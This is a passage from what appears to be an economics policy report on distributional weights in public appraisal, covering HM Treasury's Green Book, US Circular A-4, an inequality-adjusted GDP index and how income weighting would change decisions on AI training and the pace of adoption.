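British officials already have rules for weighting gains by income. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the guide to appraising public spending, sets the weight by dividing the national median household income by the median of the group that benefits, after adjusting for household size, and raising the result to the power of 1.3. The exponent is based on a review of international evidence on how fast the value of additional income declines as income rises. Officials who use weights must also show the unweighted result. They need not calculate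 weights for every project, but when redistribution is an aim or the distributional effects are highly significant, they should estimate the effects on each group's welfare.

The Treasury uses a different power when it compares people living at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0, though it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Future generations will probably be richer, so a pound will be worth less to them, and this accounts for two percentage points of the standard 3.5 per cent discount rate. With a power of 1.3, the rate would be 4.1 per cent, and an AI benefit ten years away would count for about 6 per cent less. The change that harms the poorest of the five people fails with the power the Treasury uses for distribution, but would pass with the 1.0 it uses for discounting.

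Distributional weights are harder to apply than to choose. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned a study of its own plans, *Distribution Incidence Research*, in which Batley (2026) finds the case for weights persuasive but sees three practical obstacles: few transport models separate travellers by income, the income data are not detailed enough, and nobody can reliably identify the final beneficiaries. For example, a faster train may first benefit commuters, but landlords near the station can then raise rents. Batley reports that governments rarely use distributional weights in official policy work, and never in transport.

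AI poses the same problem, because a firm's saving may not stay with its owner. An official who weighted the whole saving by the owner's income could get the result badly wrong. Weighted benefits also cannot be compared with unweighted costs. The 15.4 in the example is measured in pounds at their value to a person on the median income, so an official would have to weight the taxpayers' costs too.

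The United States let agencies use weights and then withdrew the option. The Office of Management and Budget first issued its guidance on analysing regulations, Circular A-4, in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. Two executive orders already told agencies to consider "distributive impacts", and the 2003 version urged agencies to describe them, according to a document from the American Economic Association. The 2023 version also let agencies use weights based on how the value of additional income declines as income rises. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines the modelling and data problems that this raised.

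Agencies had little time to use the 2023 guidance on weighting. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version of the circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, and the government rescinded it in February 2025. Agencies have gone back to the 2003 version, so they should still describe who gains and loses from a regulation, but they no longer have the 2023 guidance.

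### Adjusting GDP for inequality

Some economists would combine growth and distribution in one index. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposed such an index in June 2026 as a way for governments to monitor the effects of AI each year:

*index = (1 − Gini coefficient) × GDP per head ÷ consumer prices*

Kandasamy then divides the result by its value in 2010. The three inputs are public, so anyone can check the calculation. Leaving prices aside, the index for the five people rises by 3.3 per cent when only the richest gains 20, and by 10 per cent when everyone gains 10 per cent. GDP per head rises by the same amount in both cases.

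But if the poorest of the five people loses 1 and the richest gains 9, GDP per head rises by 4 per cent and the index does not change, so neither figure shows that the poorest person has lost a tenth of their income. The Gini coefficient has fixed weights based on people's rank, so in this economy a pound to the poorest person counts nine times as much as a pound to the richest, however far apart their incomes are. A government that uses distributional weights at least has to state openly the power used to calculate them.

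The proposed index also removes inflation twice. Kandasamy starts from GDP per head at constant prices, which already excludes inflation, and then divides by consumer prices. If all prices doubled and nothing else changed, the index would halve. Kandasamy defends dividing by consumer prices by saying that households buy different things from those the economy produces. That would justify correcting for the difference between consumer price inflation and inflation across the whole economy, but not removing inflation a second time.

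The US Gini coefficient rose from 40.0 to 41.8 points after 2010, which lowers the index by 3 per cent. Consumer prices rose by 24.6 per cent between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20 per cent. Most of the American gap between the index and GDP therefore reflects inflation rather than inequality. Kandasamy found that the gap widened in all G7 countries after 2022 as AI spread, but did not claim that AI caused this. Inflation was also high in those years. Kandasamy has not yet tested a version of the index that removes inflation only once.

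Only a table of results by income group would show who had lost, since neither a weighted total nor even a corrected index would do so.

### Decisions that weights would change

Weighting gains by income would change who gets AI training. With a power of 1.3, a pound counts as 2.46 for someone on half the median income and as 0.41 for someone on twice the median. A course that raises the lower earner's pay by £200 a year is then worth £492, while one that raises the higher earner's pay by £1,000 is worth £406. Officials who compared the unweighted gains would choose the second course. They could not use DSIT's estimate for its own training programme to make this comparison, because it measures additional output rather than the part workers receive in pay.

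The same weights would make the case for transfers much stronger, perhaps too strong. They would justify moving money from the higher earner to the lower earner even if five-sixths of it were lost on the way. Few governments redistribute as if they believed that, so either they care less about low earners than the formula implies or 1.3 is too high for this purpose. Because the weights describe what money is worth to the people who receive it, officials would still need a separate estimate of how much a tax reduces output.

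A region whose median income is 10 per cent below the national median would get a weight of just 1.15. A fund for that region would therefore rise in the rankings only if it were already close to the alternatives, and the advantage could disappear if much of the money went to well-off landlords or to shareholders elsewhere. Weighting by household rather than by region would reveal this. The Treasury asks officials to show local results beside national ones and to check whether a project merely moves activity from neighbouring areas. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* also describes business cases that assess all the projects a place needs together. This could help a town that needs both training and a better internet connection to benefit from AI. The 2026 Green Book adds no major new guidance on places, according to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates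 following the 2025 review*.

Weights could also affect how fast a government wants firms to adopt AI. Suppose fast adoption brings the change in which the richest person gains 21.5 and the poorest loses 1.5, while slower adoption raises everyone's income by 5 per cent. Fast adoption adds 20 to total income and slower adoption adds 10, but with a power of 1.3 their weighted values are −1.8 and +7.7. Slower adoption scores higher only because the example assumes that it spreads the gains more evenly. The OECD's scenarios show how much growth a country would give up by adopting AI slowly, but not how the remaining gain would be divided, and weights cannot settle the choice without an estimate of that division.

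Other decisions would stay the same. If two ways of buying computing power for public research benefit the same people in the same proportions, the one with the larger net benefit is the better choice with or without weights. Budget forecasters should not weight incomes, because governments collect taxes in unweighted pounds. A central bank judging whether the economy can meet demand needs unweighted output figures, and so does an electricity network operator planning for new data centres.
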